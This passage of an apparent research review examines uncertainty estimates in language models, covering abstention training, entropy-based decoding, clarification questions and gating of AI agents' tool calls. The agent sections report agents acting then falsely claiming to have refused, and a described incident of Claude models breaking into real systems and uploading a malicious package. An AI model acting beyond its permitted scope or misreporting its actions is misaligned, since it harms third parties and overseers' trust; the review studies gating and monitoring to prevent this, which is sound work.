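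That algorithm, GRPO, samples several responses to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose six of eight responses abstain and two are wrong. Each wrong response gets an adjusted reward of −1.73 whether the penalty is 1 or 9, because the larger penalty makes both its distance from the average and the standard deviation nine times as large. The penalty therefore has an effect only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

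He and colleagues leave out the division, which gives −0.75 and −6.75 instead. To stop the largest penalties from dominating, they also gradually scale down the rewards for high targets during training. Scaling all three rewards equally doesn't change which choice is best. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses rewards already scaled in this way, so with a threshold of 0.85 a right answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85.

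The change worked for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, its average abstention rate across eight benchmarks rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. One model can learn to respond to different targets, but this one fell about nine percentage points short of the 90% target. The reward encourages the right decision but doesn't ensure that the model estimates its chance of being right accurately, so anyone who needs a particular error rate still has to check it on calibration questions.

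### A controller with four actions

Thinking longer is useful if it could change the decision. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses 4 and abstaining earns 0. A system that is 70% likely to be right should then abstain. Suppose also that more reasoning has a 60% chance of raising that probability to 95% and a 40% chance of lowering it to 32.5%. The system would answer in the first case, earning 0.75 points on average, and abstain in the second. Thinking longer therefore gains 0.45 points on average, minus any penalty for the extra computation. If more reasoning could only move the probability to 65% or 75%, the system would abstain either way and the computation would be wasted. Current uncertainty doesn't show how much it would change with more reasoning, so thinking longer whenever uncertainty is moderate is only a rough rule.

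Ruffenach built a controller of this approximate kind in April 2026, on top of the small network with variational neurons. From repeated random passes through the network, the controller computes

U = 0.4 min(H/3.5, 1) + 0.4 min(I/0.5, 1) + 0.2 min(F/0.35, 1).

Here *H* is the entropy of the averaged next-token distribution and *I* is the mutual information between the random draw and the next token. *F* measures how often the most probable token changes between passes. The controller adds 0.1 if the model's confidence is below 0.20. An entropy of 4 nats, mutual information of 0.18 and a flip rate of 0.32 give a score of 0.73. All three parts measure uncertainty about the next token, not about meaning.

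Three thresholds turn the score into an action:

| Score | Action | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.607 | Predict the token | 1 |
| 0.607 to 0.750 | Run more random passes | 2 |
| 0.750 to 0.892 | Add context and run again | 3 |
| 0.892 or more | Abstain | 0.5 |

The thresholds are quantiles of the scores on validation examples. The defaults are the 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles, but for the full test the thresholds came from a search over several sets of quantiles. Quantiles fix how often the controller takes each action, so with the defaults it would abstain on about a tenth of similar examples whether the model was nearly always right or nearly always wrong.

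On 200 test examples, the controller made 180 predictions and abstained 20 times, so its coverage was 90%. It got 32 right, which is 17.8% of its predictions and 16% of all the examples. Ruffenach defines utility as overall accuracy minus 0.02 times the average cost. The average cost was 2.76, so the utility was 0.160 − 0.055, or 0.105.

Ruffenach presents this positive utility as a benefit of the controller, but the same model would score well above the controller by always predicting directly. The model's accuracy on the validation set was about 16.6%, which would give a score of about 0.146 at a cost of 1 per prediction.

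The paper doesn't report the direct policy's accuracy on the same 200 examples, so we can't be sure whether the controller did better. It did only if direct prediction got fewer than 25 of them right. The validation accuracy suggests about 33, with a standard deviation of about 5, so this is possible but unlikely. The paper reports a rate of 0.0994 for errors that the controller avoided, but that figure leaves out correct predictions that the controller changed to wrong ones or withheld, and it doesn't correspond to a whole number out of 200.

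The utility formula also has no penalty for a wrong prediction. Abstaining has a cost half a unit lower than predicting, which adds only 0.01 to the utility, so it is the better choice only when the prediction has less than a 1% chance of being right. The test therefore couldn't show the main advantage of abstaining, which is avoiding harmful errors. The entropy part of the score may also have been of little use, because all entropies above a cap of 3.5 nats count the same. The model's average loss was 5.4 nats, so its entropy probably exceeded the cap on many examples. The experiment shows that a controller can use internal uncertainty to choose among several actions, but it gives no good evidence that these actions help.

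### Stopping partway through the reasoning

There is better evidence for abandoning a chain of reasoning that is going badly. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) estimate at every token the probability that the final answer will be right. If that probability falls below a set value *r*, the system stops and abstains.

Davidov and colleagues use the earlier rule in another form, giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and *r* for abstaining. Adding *c* to each of the earlier rewards and dividing by 1 + *c* produces this scale, with *r* = *c*/(1 + *c*). If the penalty for an error, *c*, is 4, the system should therefore stop when the probability of a right answer falls below 0.8. Raising *r* makes the system stop more often and should make the remaining answers more accurate, although the paper states the reverse in two places.

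The estimate comes from a small two-layer network that reads the language model's last hidden state. To train it, the researchers generated complete solutions and labelled every token of each solution with whether the final answer was right. The network thus learns the probability of eventual success given the prefix, which is not an entropy. They tested it on two models, Phi-3 mini and Qwen2.5-Math 7B, and compared it with methods that decide once, either at the prompt or after a fixed number of tokens. The table gives the accuracy of the remaining answers on competition mathematics problems when each method abstained on 90% of them:

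| Model | Never abstaining | Best method at the prompt | Best method at a fixed token | Checking every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 mini | 16% | 34% | 33% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 43% | 69% | 75% | 91% |

These accuracy gains are large, but abstaining on 90% of problems is extreme. Per 1,000 problems, Phi-3 mini would give 64 right answers instead of 160, and Qwen 91 instead of 430. On GSM8K, where both models were already right nearly 90% of the time, abstaining on 10% of the problems raised accuracy on the rest to 92%.

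The method also saves computation, since on average it stopped in the first half of the solution. It saved 63 to 86% as much as abstaining at the prompt, which avoids writing anything, when the abstention rate was 10%, and 92 to 95% as much when the rate was 90%. A network trained on one set of mathematics problems still beat the other methods on the other set, so it had probably learned more than the features of one dataset.

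Davidov and colleagues prove that, with exact probabilities, their rule is at least as good as never abstaining. Waiting can still do better than the rule, because a poor start can recover. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong answer 0 and abstaining 0.5, and the current chance of success is 0.4. After another paragraph, that chance will be 0.9 with probability 1/3 and 0.15 with probability 2/3. Abstaining now yields 0.5. Waiting, then continuing only if the chance rises to 0.9, yields an average of 0.9 × 1/3 + 0.5 × 2/3, or about 0.63, before any penalty for the extra tokens. The rule stops too early here because it ignores the option of abstaining later.

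The estimates must also be calibrated for *r* to have its intended meaning. The researchers mostly avoided this requirement by choosing a threshold that produced a given abstention rate on held-out problems. On new problems from the same source, the actual abstention rate was within 1.2 percentage points of the intended one on average. This method does not control how often the remaining answers are wrong.

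### Spending more computation at uncertain tokens

Several decoding methods use token entropy as a measure of uncertainty. When it is high, they follow multiple continuations and later choose among them; otherwise, they generate the next token as usual. A system can do this without extra training because the model already computes the next-token probabilities.

In *Entropy-informed Decoding* (Evans, Ganesh and Ardon, 2026), the number of branches is proportional to the token entropy divided by its maximum. With a limit of five branches, a token at 60% of the maximum gets three. The usual alternative, beam search, keeps a fixed number of partial answers at every step. The researchers compared the two with Llama 3.2 3B, using a beam search that kept three partial answers and always explored 1,200 branches:

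| Test | Greedy decoding | Beam search | Entropy-informed decoding | Branches explored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 73.5% | 81.5% | 80.5% | 598 |
| MATH-500 | 27.4% | 29.2% | 32.8% | 840 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 27.0% | 28.8% | 31.3% | 965 |
| SciBench (science) | 4.9% | 6.9% | 7.4% | 1,018 |

The accuracy differences from beam search are within the margins of error, so the clearer benefit is using fewer branches. The saving in time may be smaller than the reduction in branches, because a varying number of branches is harder to run in parallel.

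*Cautious Next Token Prediction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) samples whole phrases instead. At an uncertain token, the model writes several continuations up to the next punctuation mark and keeps the one with the lowest perplexity. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 79.4% to 81.6% on GSM8K and from 41.5% to 47.1% on a sample of 200 harder problems, but used about three times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. The proof that the method improves accuracy assumes that the right continuation always has the lowest perplexity, but a model that has learned a common falsehood will often assign the false continuation a higher probability. In one test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, combining the method with a vote over 40 answers lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 78.3% to 71.7%.

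Token entropy can be high when a model is unsure only how to word a settled answer. All methods that branch where token entropy is high then produce several versions of that answer. They also miss steps that the model gets wrong confidently, because token entropy is low there and they explore no alternative where one is needed.

In *Entropy-Tree*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to filter out uncertainty about phrasing. Their method branches only if a token is in the top fifth for entropy and its most probable candidate also passes a threshold for attention to earlier text. This is meant to exclude words such as "the" and "it", where the model is often only choosing between sentence structures. But attention is an indirect sign of importance and doesn't show whether two branches will reach different conclusions.

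With 20 branches, Qwen2.5 7B produced at least one right solution on 83.4% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 80.6% for 20 independent samples. For Qwen2.5 14B, branching did worse than independent sampling, at 85.6% compared with 88.4%. Achieving these scores in practice would also require a way to pick out the right solution. Branching at high-entropy tokens did better than branching at random positions, so token entropy helps locate useful places to branch, even though it includes uncertainty about wording.

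Wei and colleagues also compute entropy over the final answers in the tree. In most tests, this detected errors slightly better than entropy over independent samples. But a tree can distort the distribution. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and each gets a branch, counting the branches equally gives an entropy of 0.69 nats instead of 0.33. An estimate of semantic entropy would have to weight each branch by its probability.

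A better trigger would be uncertainty about meaning, and Evans and colleagues name branching over meanings as a direction for future work.

### Asking the user

When a request is ambiguous, the useful action is to ask the user what they meant. Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026), in *CLAIM*, use entropy over meanings to teach a model when to do this. To build each training example, their system works as follows:

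1. Five different language models each answer the request once.
2. The system groups the answers by meaning and computes the entropy. A value of at least 0.45 nats suggests that the request is unclear.
3. Another model judges directly whether the request lacks important information. If this conflicts with the entropy, a further model decides.
4. For an unclear request, the system writes three possible questions, each with a simulated reply from the user. The five models answer again with each reply, and the system keeps the question that reduces entropy most.

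With five models, the lowest possible entropy above zero is 0.50 nats, which occurs when four agree and one differs. A threshold of 0.45 therefore flags every request on which not all the models agree.

In step 4, suppose the first answers fall into groups of two, two and one, with an entropy of 1.05 nats. If a reply about the user's budget would leave one model in disagreement, it lowers the entropy by 0.55 nats, while a reply about the city that makes all five agree lowers it by the full 1.05, so the system asks about the city. Each question gets only one simulated reply, so the measured gain depends partly on that reply. Averaging over several possible replies would give a fuller estimate.

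The researchers used about 10,000 such examples to train Llama 3.1 8B. The trained model decides in a single pass and computes no entropy when it talks to users. The table gives its accuracy in deciding whether to ask. ClariLM is an earlier method, partly by the same researchers, that used about 120,000 training examples. The "entropy labels only" and "both labels" versions leave out CLAIM's final stage of reinforcement learning:

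| Test | Always asking | Entropy labels only | Both labels | CLAIM | ClariLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClariLM's test set | 61.9% | 74.6% | 79.6% | 81.9% | 81.3% |
| IN3 (vague tasks) | 88.0% | 79.6% | 85.2% | 87.0% | 89.7% |
| CLAMBER (general requests) | 50.0% | 48.6% | 62.0% | 65.2% | 64.2% |

CLAIM roughly matches ClariLM with far less training data. But on IN3, where most requests are unclear, always asking would have been slightly more accurate than CLAIM. On CLAMBER, the model trained on entropy labels alone did no better than chance. One likely reason is that models also disagree when some of them lack knowledge, and asking the user can't fix that. Entropy was more useful for choosing which question to ask. Without that step, the share of questions that asked about the right missing detail fell from 55% to 43% on ClariLM's test set.

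Yang and colleagues also tried sampling one model several times instead of five models. On IN3, where 88% of the requests needed clarification, entropy from one model flagged only 34%, compared with 73% for five models. A single model may interpret an unclear request the same way every time, so its semantic entropy can be low even when the user meant something else.

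## Can uncertainty estimates gate the actions of AI agents?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools, such as web search, file editors or e-mail, and reading the results before it chooses the next step. A gate is a rule that uses a score to allow, delay or block that step. Existing uncertainty scores are moderately good at spotting runs that will fail. They are much worse at finding the step where intervening would help, and they don't measure harm. Most of the evidence is on scores based on token probabilities or agents' stated confidence. Researchers have tested semantic entropy in this role only on a small scale.

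### When two actions count as the same

Semantic entropy groups answers by meaning. For tool calls, the natural equivalent is to group them by effect, so that two calls belong together if they would leave the world in the same state. Suppose a user asks an agent to clear out an old folder, and five samples of its next command are as follows:

| Sampled command | Effect |
|---|---|
| `rm -r build/old` | Deletes the folder |
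| `rm -rf ./build/old` | Deletes the folder |
| `find build/old -delete` | Deletes the folder |
| `mv build/old archive/` | Moves the folder to the archive |
| `mv ./build/old archive/old` | Moves the folder to the archive |

All five commands differ as text, so the entropy over strings is ln 5, or 1.61 nats. They have only two distinct effects, with shares of 0.6 and 0.4, so the entropy over effects is 0.67 nats. The grouping depends on the machine's state as well as the text. If the archive already contains a folder called "old" with files in it, the fourth command fails and the fifth puts the new folder inside the existing one.

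The two effects also need different thresholds. Assume the shares are accurate probabilities of what the user wants. A deletion is hard to undo, so suppose a mistaken one loses nine times as much as a correct one gains. By the rule in the previous section, the system should then delete only if it is more than 90% sure, and 60% is too low. A mistaken move is easy to reverse. If it loses half as much as a correct one gains, the threshold is 33%, and 40% is enough. The average scores are −3.0 for deleting and +0.1 for moving, so the gate should block the deletion and allow the move, even though the deletion is more likely to be what the user wants. A threshold on entropy can't do this, because the entropy of 0.67 nats is computed over the whole set of samples and doesn't depend on what any of the commands would do.

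Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, that two situations with the same risk of failure can call for different responses if the agent can recover from failure in only one of them.

Few researchers have computed entropy over effects. *Tools in the Loop* (2025) applies semantic entropy to the final answers of systems that use tools. It leaves out the tool calls, which were simple in its tests, but recommends grouping equivalent calls when they can be written in many ways. *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* (2026) compares agents on two kinds of tool interface. It translates each sampled output into a common set of actions and computes the entropy over those actions. Outputs that can't be translated count separately as failures, so a model that often writes unusable calls can still have low entropy.

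Another option is to let a language model judge whether two calls match. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 in this role. It labelled 97.6% of 1,602 identical pairs as entailment. It labelled as contradiction 93.9% of 343 pairs with the same tool but different arguments, and all 695 pairs with different tools. The labels for different tools may have been right for this sample, but that label would be wrong for `rm` and `find` in the example above. A more reliable test is to run both commands in a copy of the environment and compare the results. This works for files and databases but not for e-mails or payments, which are among the actions that most need a gate.

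If the list of permitted actions is short, a system can compute entropy without sampling. *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses* (2026) computes it directly from the model's probabilities for 17 actions (16 tools and a reply to the user), so the maximum is ln 17, or 2.83 nats. The entropy is the same whether the model puts 90% on looking up a record or 90% on changing one, so the paper also tracks the total probability of the seven tools that change data. A gate could use that total as a rough warning.

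### Semantic entropy as a gate

In *ReDAct*, Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026) tested semantic entropy as a measure of uncertainty about individual actions, but chose a different measure. In their system, a small model proposes each action, and a larger model takes over the step if the small model's uncertainty is above a threshold. To choose a measure, they ran an agent in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and had GPT-5.2 label 2,411 steps as right or wrong. Semantic entropy detected the wrong steps with an AUROC of 0.665, compared with 0.710 for the average token entropy of the action.

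This is weak evidence against semantic entropy. The agent had to copy its action exactly from a list of available commands, so there were no paraphrases to group. An agent that writes its own shell commands can express the same action in many ways, so grouping might help it more.

The gate used token measures to decide when to hand a step from a small model to a large one. With Qwen3 80B as the small model and GPT-5.2 as the large one, a perplexity threshold raised the success rate from 68.3% to 80.8%. GPT-5.2 alone reached 78.3%, with nearly seven times as many large-model calls. But handing over steps at random reached 77.0%, so most of the improvement came from using the large model for some steps, and less than four points came from choosing which steps. The gate also called the large model mostly late in an episode, after the small one had already gone wrong, which would be too late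 to prevent a mistake such as a deletion.

One published system uses semantic entropy as a gate. In *Semantic Uncertainty-Guided Orchestration in Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a coordinating agent sends questions to worker agents and treats a response as suspect if its semantic entropy is above 1.1. In a run where this was the only check, a worker wrongly named Andrew Mellon as the founder of the University of Pittsburgh. The response's entropy was 1.01, so it passed, and the coordinator based its final answer on it.

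The paper presents this as a consistent error, which semantic entropy can't detect. I'm less sure that consistency is to blame, because 1.01 nats is the entropy of about 2.7 equally likely meanings.

The gate was also too loose, because a threshold of 1.1 accepts even three equally likely answers, whose entropy is 1.10. The result comes from a single run, in which the gate controlled which text the coordinator accepted. No published agent appears to gate irreversible tool calls by the semantic entropy of their effects.

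### Errors over many steps

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes 10 steps without an error 90% of the time, but 100 steps only 37% of the time. Real steps are not independent, so even perfectly calibrated confidence at each step doesn't determine how often all the steps succeed. For example, when two steps each succeed 90% of the time, both succeed 81% of the time if they are independent, 90% if they always fail together, and 80% if they never fail together.

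In tests on four models with runs of up to 50 steps, Lin and colleagues found that agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) shows how run length can make a score misleadingly good. The product of GPT-5.1's stated confidence values over the steps of each ALFWorld run predicted success with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.96, depending on the prompt. Replacing every confidence value with a random number gave 0.92 to 0.94. Longer runs have smaller products and fail more often, so the score mostly reflected run length.

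A gate also has to intervene at the right step. In *From Uncertainty to Action*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) took 1,864 runs by two open models and tried each of four interventions at every step except the last. The interventions included asking the agent to reflect on its goal and letting a stronger model write the next action. Letting the agent finish after each intervention produced about 82,000 continuations.

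On AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps, a classifier using 14 uncertainty measures identified failing runs with an AUROC of up to 0.73. The measures were far worse at ranking the steps within a failing run by how much an intervention would help. When the intervention was advice based on past failures, the best measure's median rank correlation with the actual benefit was only 0.15. False alarms were also harmful, since intervening at a random step in a run that would have succeeded lowered its score by up to 0.32 on average, on a scale of 0 to 1.

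Li and colleagues then trained a monitor to predict the benefit of intervening at each step, and limited how often it disturbed successful runs. The monitor improved results by an average of 7.8 points over leaving the agent alone, and beat the strongest of five earlier uncertainty-based methods in 11 of 12 settings. This is the best evidence that uncertainty can guide interventions, though the monitor had to learn how to interpret the signals from measured outcomes. They left out semantic entropy because it requires generating several outputs at every step.

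The software that connects a model to its tools can change what an uncertainty signal means. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), a group of long, wrong runs had low token entropy under one such program, but wrong runs had higher entropy than right ones under another. An entropy threshold set for one program would therefore be unsafe to reuse with the other.

### When to take the reading

Linear probes can often predict whether a model will call a tool before it writes any reasoning. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained such probes on two small reasoning models, Qwen3 4B and GLM-Z1 9B. Just before the first reasoning token, the AUROC was above 0.90 on both test sets for both models, and above 0.95 in three of the four cases. About 5% of the way through the reasoning, the AUROC dropped, then it recovered to nearly 1 by the end. The predictions made before reasoning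 matched those made at the end more than 80% of the time.

The researchers also changed the hidden states along the direction that separates the two choices. When they pushed towards a tool call at the strongest settings, the model made one in 21 to 79% of the cases where it otherwise would not have. Pushing along a direction taken from an unrelated task changed no decisions. In one example, a user asked for a song, and the only available tool set the volume. Qwen3 4B normally declined to use the tool, but after the change it argued for setting the volume to 100 and did so.

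If the reasoning mostly justifies a choice the model has already made, the commitment problem applies here too, and a gate should record an uncertainty estimate before the reasoning starts. It also needs a second estimate after the tool call is complete but before it runs, because some choices change during the reasoning and the model's early state may not determine the call's arguments.

*Brief Is Better* (2026) used entropy over which function the model would call, measured before any reasoning, to decide whether to allow a short stretch of reasoning. The best such rule got 64.0% of tasks right, the same as always allowing 32 tokens of reasoning. Many tasks had an obvious function but complicated arguments, so entropy over the function was low where reasoning would have helped.

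The probes are also a limited basis for a gate because they predict what the model will do rather than how uncertain the choice is. Some of their accuracy may come from features of the prompt, since many test questions come with no suitable tool.

Entropy readings may be more useful at some steps than at others. For the web agents in *ExpSeek* (2026), entropy separated right from wrong steps with an AUROC of 0.72 at the answer step, but only 0.62 at intermediate steps. Agents explore at intermediate steps, so high entropy is normal there even when nothing is wrong.

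### Reasons to stop that appear midway

Some reasons not to act become visible only after the agent has started. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 263 task pairs in 42 simulated environments. One task in each pair is safe to carry out, and the other has a single change that should make the agent refuse or ask, such as a missing detail or two conflicting records. The agent can spot the problem from the request or the list of tools in 63% of the pairs, but in the other 37% the problem appears only in what a tool returns.

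Paired accuracy is the share of pairs in which the agent handles both tasks correctly. An agent that always acts scores zero, as does one that always refuses. Across 17 models, the scores ranged from 33.0% for GPT-4o to 59.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with an average of 45.7%. Similar scores can hide very different behaviour:

| Model | Acts when it should | Abstains when it should | Paired accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
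| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |

All 17 models are older than the leading systems of late 2026, so the absolute scores are probably out of date, and the pattern of failures is more informative. Models abstained about as often on tasks that would change data (58.5%) as on tasks that only asked for information (61.8%), so they were no more careful when their actions risked a lasting effect. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In 2.6% of the tasks that called for abstention, the agent acted and then claimed to have refused.

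Among the failures on problems that appeared midway, 74% came after a tool had returned the warning sign. An agent that reads a warning and carries on may well do the same in every sample. Entropy over its actions would then be low just when a gate should block it. The benchmark ran each task once per model and tested no uncertainty gate, so it can't show how often this happens.

Developers can also do without a score and train agents to stop when they can't handle a request. *EARS* (Xie, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trained specialised agents in a commercial shopping platform's assistant to return a reason in these cases, such as missing information or a request meant for another agent. The share of correct responses rose from 68.5% to 78.9%. The coordinating agent can use the reason to decide whether to ask the user or send the request elsewhere, which it couldn't do from a single uncertainty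 score.

### Asking the user

Matsnev tries to draw a similar distinction with two scores. At every step, the agent writes its confidence in the action and, separately, its uncertainty about the request. The second score runs from 0 for a fully specified request to 1 for one that lacks critical details, and the agent asks the user for clarification when it is 0.5 or above. The model generates both scores as text, so neither measures semantic entropy or token entropy.

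The tests used five models on ALFWorld and on WebShop, a simulated online store, with details removed from half of the tasks. On ALFWorld, the average F1 score for asking at the right time was 73% higher than with a single confidence score. But an agent that asked on every task would get an F1 of about 0.67, because half of the tasks needed a question:

| Test | Average F1 with two scores | F1 from always asking | Average accuracy with two scores |
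|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.68 | 0.67 | 68% |
| WebShop | 0.46 | 0.67 | 49% |

The method therefore has some ability to pick out unclear requests on ALFWorld but, on average, none on WebShop. Across all the tests, it also lowered task success slightly, from 28.6% with a single score to 27.0%. Matsnev found that agents spent much of their reasoning on whether the request was clear and little on the action. With every method, GPT-5.1's stated confidence was well above its success rate.

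An agent can instead compute entropy over possible interpretations of a request, but the threshold is hard to set. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) includes a baseline that keeps five interpretations and answers once the entropy over them is low enough. For Llama 3 70B, the best threshold was about 1.2 nats in the setup where the agent decided when to end the conversation and 0.24 nats where the user did. A threshold that suits one setup could make the same model ask far too many or too few questions in another.

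*Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) instead sets its threshold with a conformal method. The robot keeps every plan that passes the calibrated threshold, acts if only one remains and otherwise asks a person. Lin and colleagues explain that guarantees for single decisions weaken over a long task. If each decision has at most a 5% chance of error, the only general guarantee for ten decisions is that the chance of at least one error is at most 50%.

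### Doubt about the action and probability of harm

Entropy over actions shows whether an agent would choose the same thing again. A gate meant to prevent damage needs the probability that the action causes harm. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a guardrail that considers several hypotheses about the world, each weighted by how well it fits the data. For a proposed action *a* and data *D*, one version finds the hypothesis *h* with the largest value of

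P(h | D) × P(harm | a, h).

It then blocks the action if P(harm | a, h) for that hypothesis is above a limit. If the true hypothesis is the most probable one, this rule can't underestimate the risk. The chosen hypothesis has at least as large a product as the true one and is no more probable, so its probability of harm must be at least as high.

Suppose an agent is 99% sure that it is in a simulation, where an attack would be harmless. If its surroundings are real, the attack has a 90% chance of doing damage. The average probability of harm is 0.9%, which would pass a limit of 5%. The guardrail instead multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability of harm under it, and uses the hypothesis with the larger product. The products are 0 for the simulation and 0.009 for the real world, so the guardrail puts the risk at 90% and blocks the attack. The entropy might still be zero,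 because ten samples of the agent's next action could all be the same attack. An agent choosing among five ways to search a library catalogue has high entropy but almost no chance of doing harm.

The main objection is that this guardrail could block nearly every action, because almost any action is harmful under some conceivable hypothesis. Dropping the least plausible hypotheses would reduce the problem but could remove the true one. The guardrail also needs a definition of harm and believable probabilities for the hypotheses, and nobody yet has a practical way to compute those probabilities for a large agent. Bengio and colleagues mainly offer theory and treat the practical version as an open problem.

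Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes failures of the kind in the example. In four incidents, Claude models in cybersecurity tests broke into real systems outside the test. Their instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had given them internet access. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

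Uncertainty over the models' actions was probably low in these cases. For a model that treats its surroundings as a simulation, the obvious next step is to continue the attack. Repeated samples might have used different commands, but many would have had the same effect, and grouping them by effect would have lowered the entropy further. Anthropic could test this by replaying a run up to the harmful step and sampling the next action many times.

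The important uncertainty was whether the systems were real. A gate could ask the model this separately before each attack, but a model that discounts evidence that the systems are real may answer "simulation" every time. Even a small probability that they are real is enough to trigger the harm guardrail, but the same model could make the same mistake when estimating that probability. A second model might judge better if it sees the evidence without the instructions describing a simulation.

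Fixed limits on what an agent can do don't depend on uncertainty estimates. Lin and colleagues describe systems that withhold whole classes of irreversible operations according to their risk, however confident the agent is. Cutting off internet access is one such limit, and it failed in Anthropic's tests.

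## When does semantic entropy give the wrong signal?

Semantic entropy is near zero when a model repeats the same wrong answer in every sample. An agent that mistakes a real system for a simulation may likewise choose the same harmful action every time. Semantic entropy can also mislead because the system groups answers badly, because a question has several right answers, or because of how the system draws its samples. Most of the evidence comes from testing how well sampled semantic entropy detects wrong answers, but these results also matter for internal estimators, which are trained to predict semantic entropy.

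### The same wrong answer every time

Errors that a model repeats across samples limit how well semantic entropy can detect mistakes. Suppose that for half of a model's errors and 80% of its right answers, all the samples fall into one cluster, so the entropy is zero. Suppose also that every other error has higher entropy than any right answer. The AUROC, which no choice of threshold can raise, is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (0.8 × 0.5), or 0.70, because a tie counts as half.

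In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) measured how often this collapse happens. They tested Llama 3.3 70B and three OpenAI models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1-mini) on seven datasets, usually with ten samples at temperature 1. The share of wrongly answered questions whose samples all fell into one cluster ranged from 39% on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, to 99% on summaries of invented financial texts.

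The 99% probably overstates how often a model repeats exactly the same error. Pawar and colleagues put two answers in one cluster if their embeddings were similar enough, without testing for entailment. Two summaries that differ only in a company's name or a revenue figure have very similar embeddings. When they computed entropy directly from the similarities, without clustering, GPT-5.4's AUROC on the summaries rose from 0.49 to 0.75, so the samples had differences that were lost in clustering. GPT-4.1-mini showed no such gain.

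Token probabilities can help when all the sampled answers fall into one cluster. Pawar and colleagues computed a score that adds two quantities: the average token entropy of the ten answers, taken over the few most likely tokens at each position, and the variance of the answers' average log-probabilities. On these single-cluster questions, the median score was higher for wrong answers than for right ones on six of the seven datasets. But between 21% and 56% of the wrong answers, depending on the dataset, scored below the median right answer. A useless score would put 50% there, so the token score did worse than chance on SQuAD.

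The table gives the AUROC over all questions for GPT-5.4:

| Dataset | Semantic entropy | Token score |
|---|---|---|
| Finance and law facts | 0.507 | 0.721 |
| AmbigQA | 0.623 | 0.630 |
| Financial summaries | 0.492 | 0.560 |
| HotpotQA (multi-step questions) | 0.624 | 0.709 |
| SQuAD, with passages | 0.481 | 0.745 |
| Long financial and legal documents | 0.620 | 0.685 |
| Amounts on handwritten cheques | 0.500 | 0.812 |

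The provider returned only one candidate token per position for GPT-5.4, so the first part of its token score was always zero. The whole advantage therefore came from how much the model's confidence varied between answers. The advantage doesn't hold for every model, since the same score had an AUROC of 0.451 for GPT-4.1-mini on SQuAD, which is worse than guessing. Each dataset had at most 200 questions, and the long-document set had only 30.

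### Certain errors about facts the model knows

A repeated error doesn't always mean the model has learned something false. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B each question six times, and counted a fact as known if all six answers were right. When they added ordinary instructions to the prompt and asked again, the models got 4 to 14% of the known facts wrong. Llama, for example, had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered "Arctic fox" after an instruction to be truthful and accurate.

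The researchers next checked how certain the models were of these errors, using token probability, the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated errors from right answers. Depending on the model, dataset and measure, 9 to 43% of the errors counted as certain. For semantic entropy, an error counted as certain if its entropy was below the threshold, even if it wasn't zero. By this measure, 11% of errors were certain for the base version of Mistral on TriviaQA, and 31% for its instruction-tuned version on a set of Google Search questions.

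Some high-certainty errors would occur by chance at any threshold, but the same questions tended to produce them under different instructions. On the search questions, with certainty measured by semantic entropy, the sets of high-certainty errors from two prompt styles overlapped by 13 to 27%, compared with 4 to 10% for random sets of errors of the same size. Methods that abstain when certainty is low also caught a much smaller share of high-certainty errors than of errors in general, while a probe trained on errors caught only a slightly smaller share.

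Sampling one prompt repeatedly can't reveal an error that depends on the prompt's wording, but rewording the question might. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B factual questions with ten rewordings each, and also varied the instructions and sampling settings. For 62% of the wrong answers, at least one variation produced the right answer. The right answer was still uncommon, typically appearing for 17% of rewordings with Gemma and 13% with Llama in a larger pool of 30.

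At those rates, ten samples that each used a different wording would include at least one right answer 84% of the time for Gemma and 75% for Llama, if the samples were independent. One right answer alongside nine identical wrong ones raises semantic entropy from zero to 0.33 nats. The effect on detection is unknown, because rewording could also make a model's right answers more varied, and Kim and colleagues used the rewordings to classify errors, not to compute semantic entropy. Detecting errors that persist under every rewording requires outside information, a detector trained on errors, or perhaps an ensemble whose members learned different things.

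### Does Semantic Energy measure missing knowledge?

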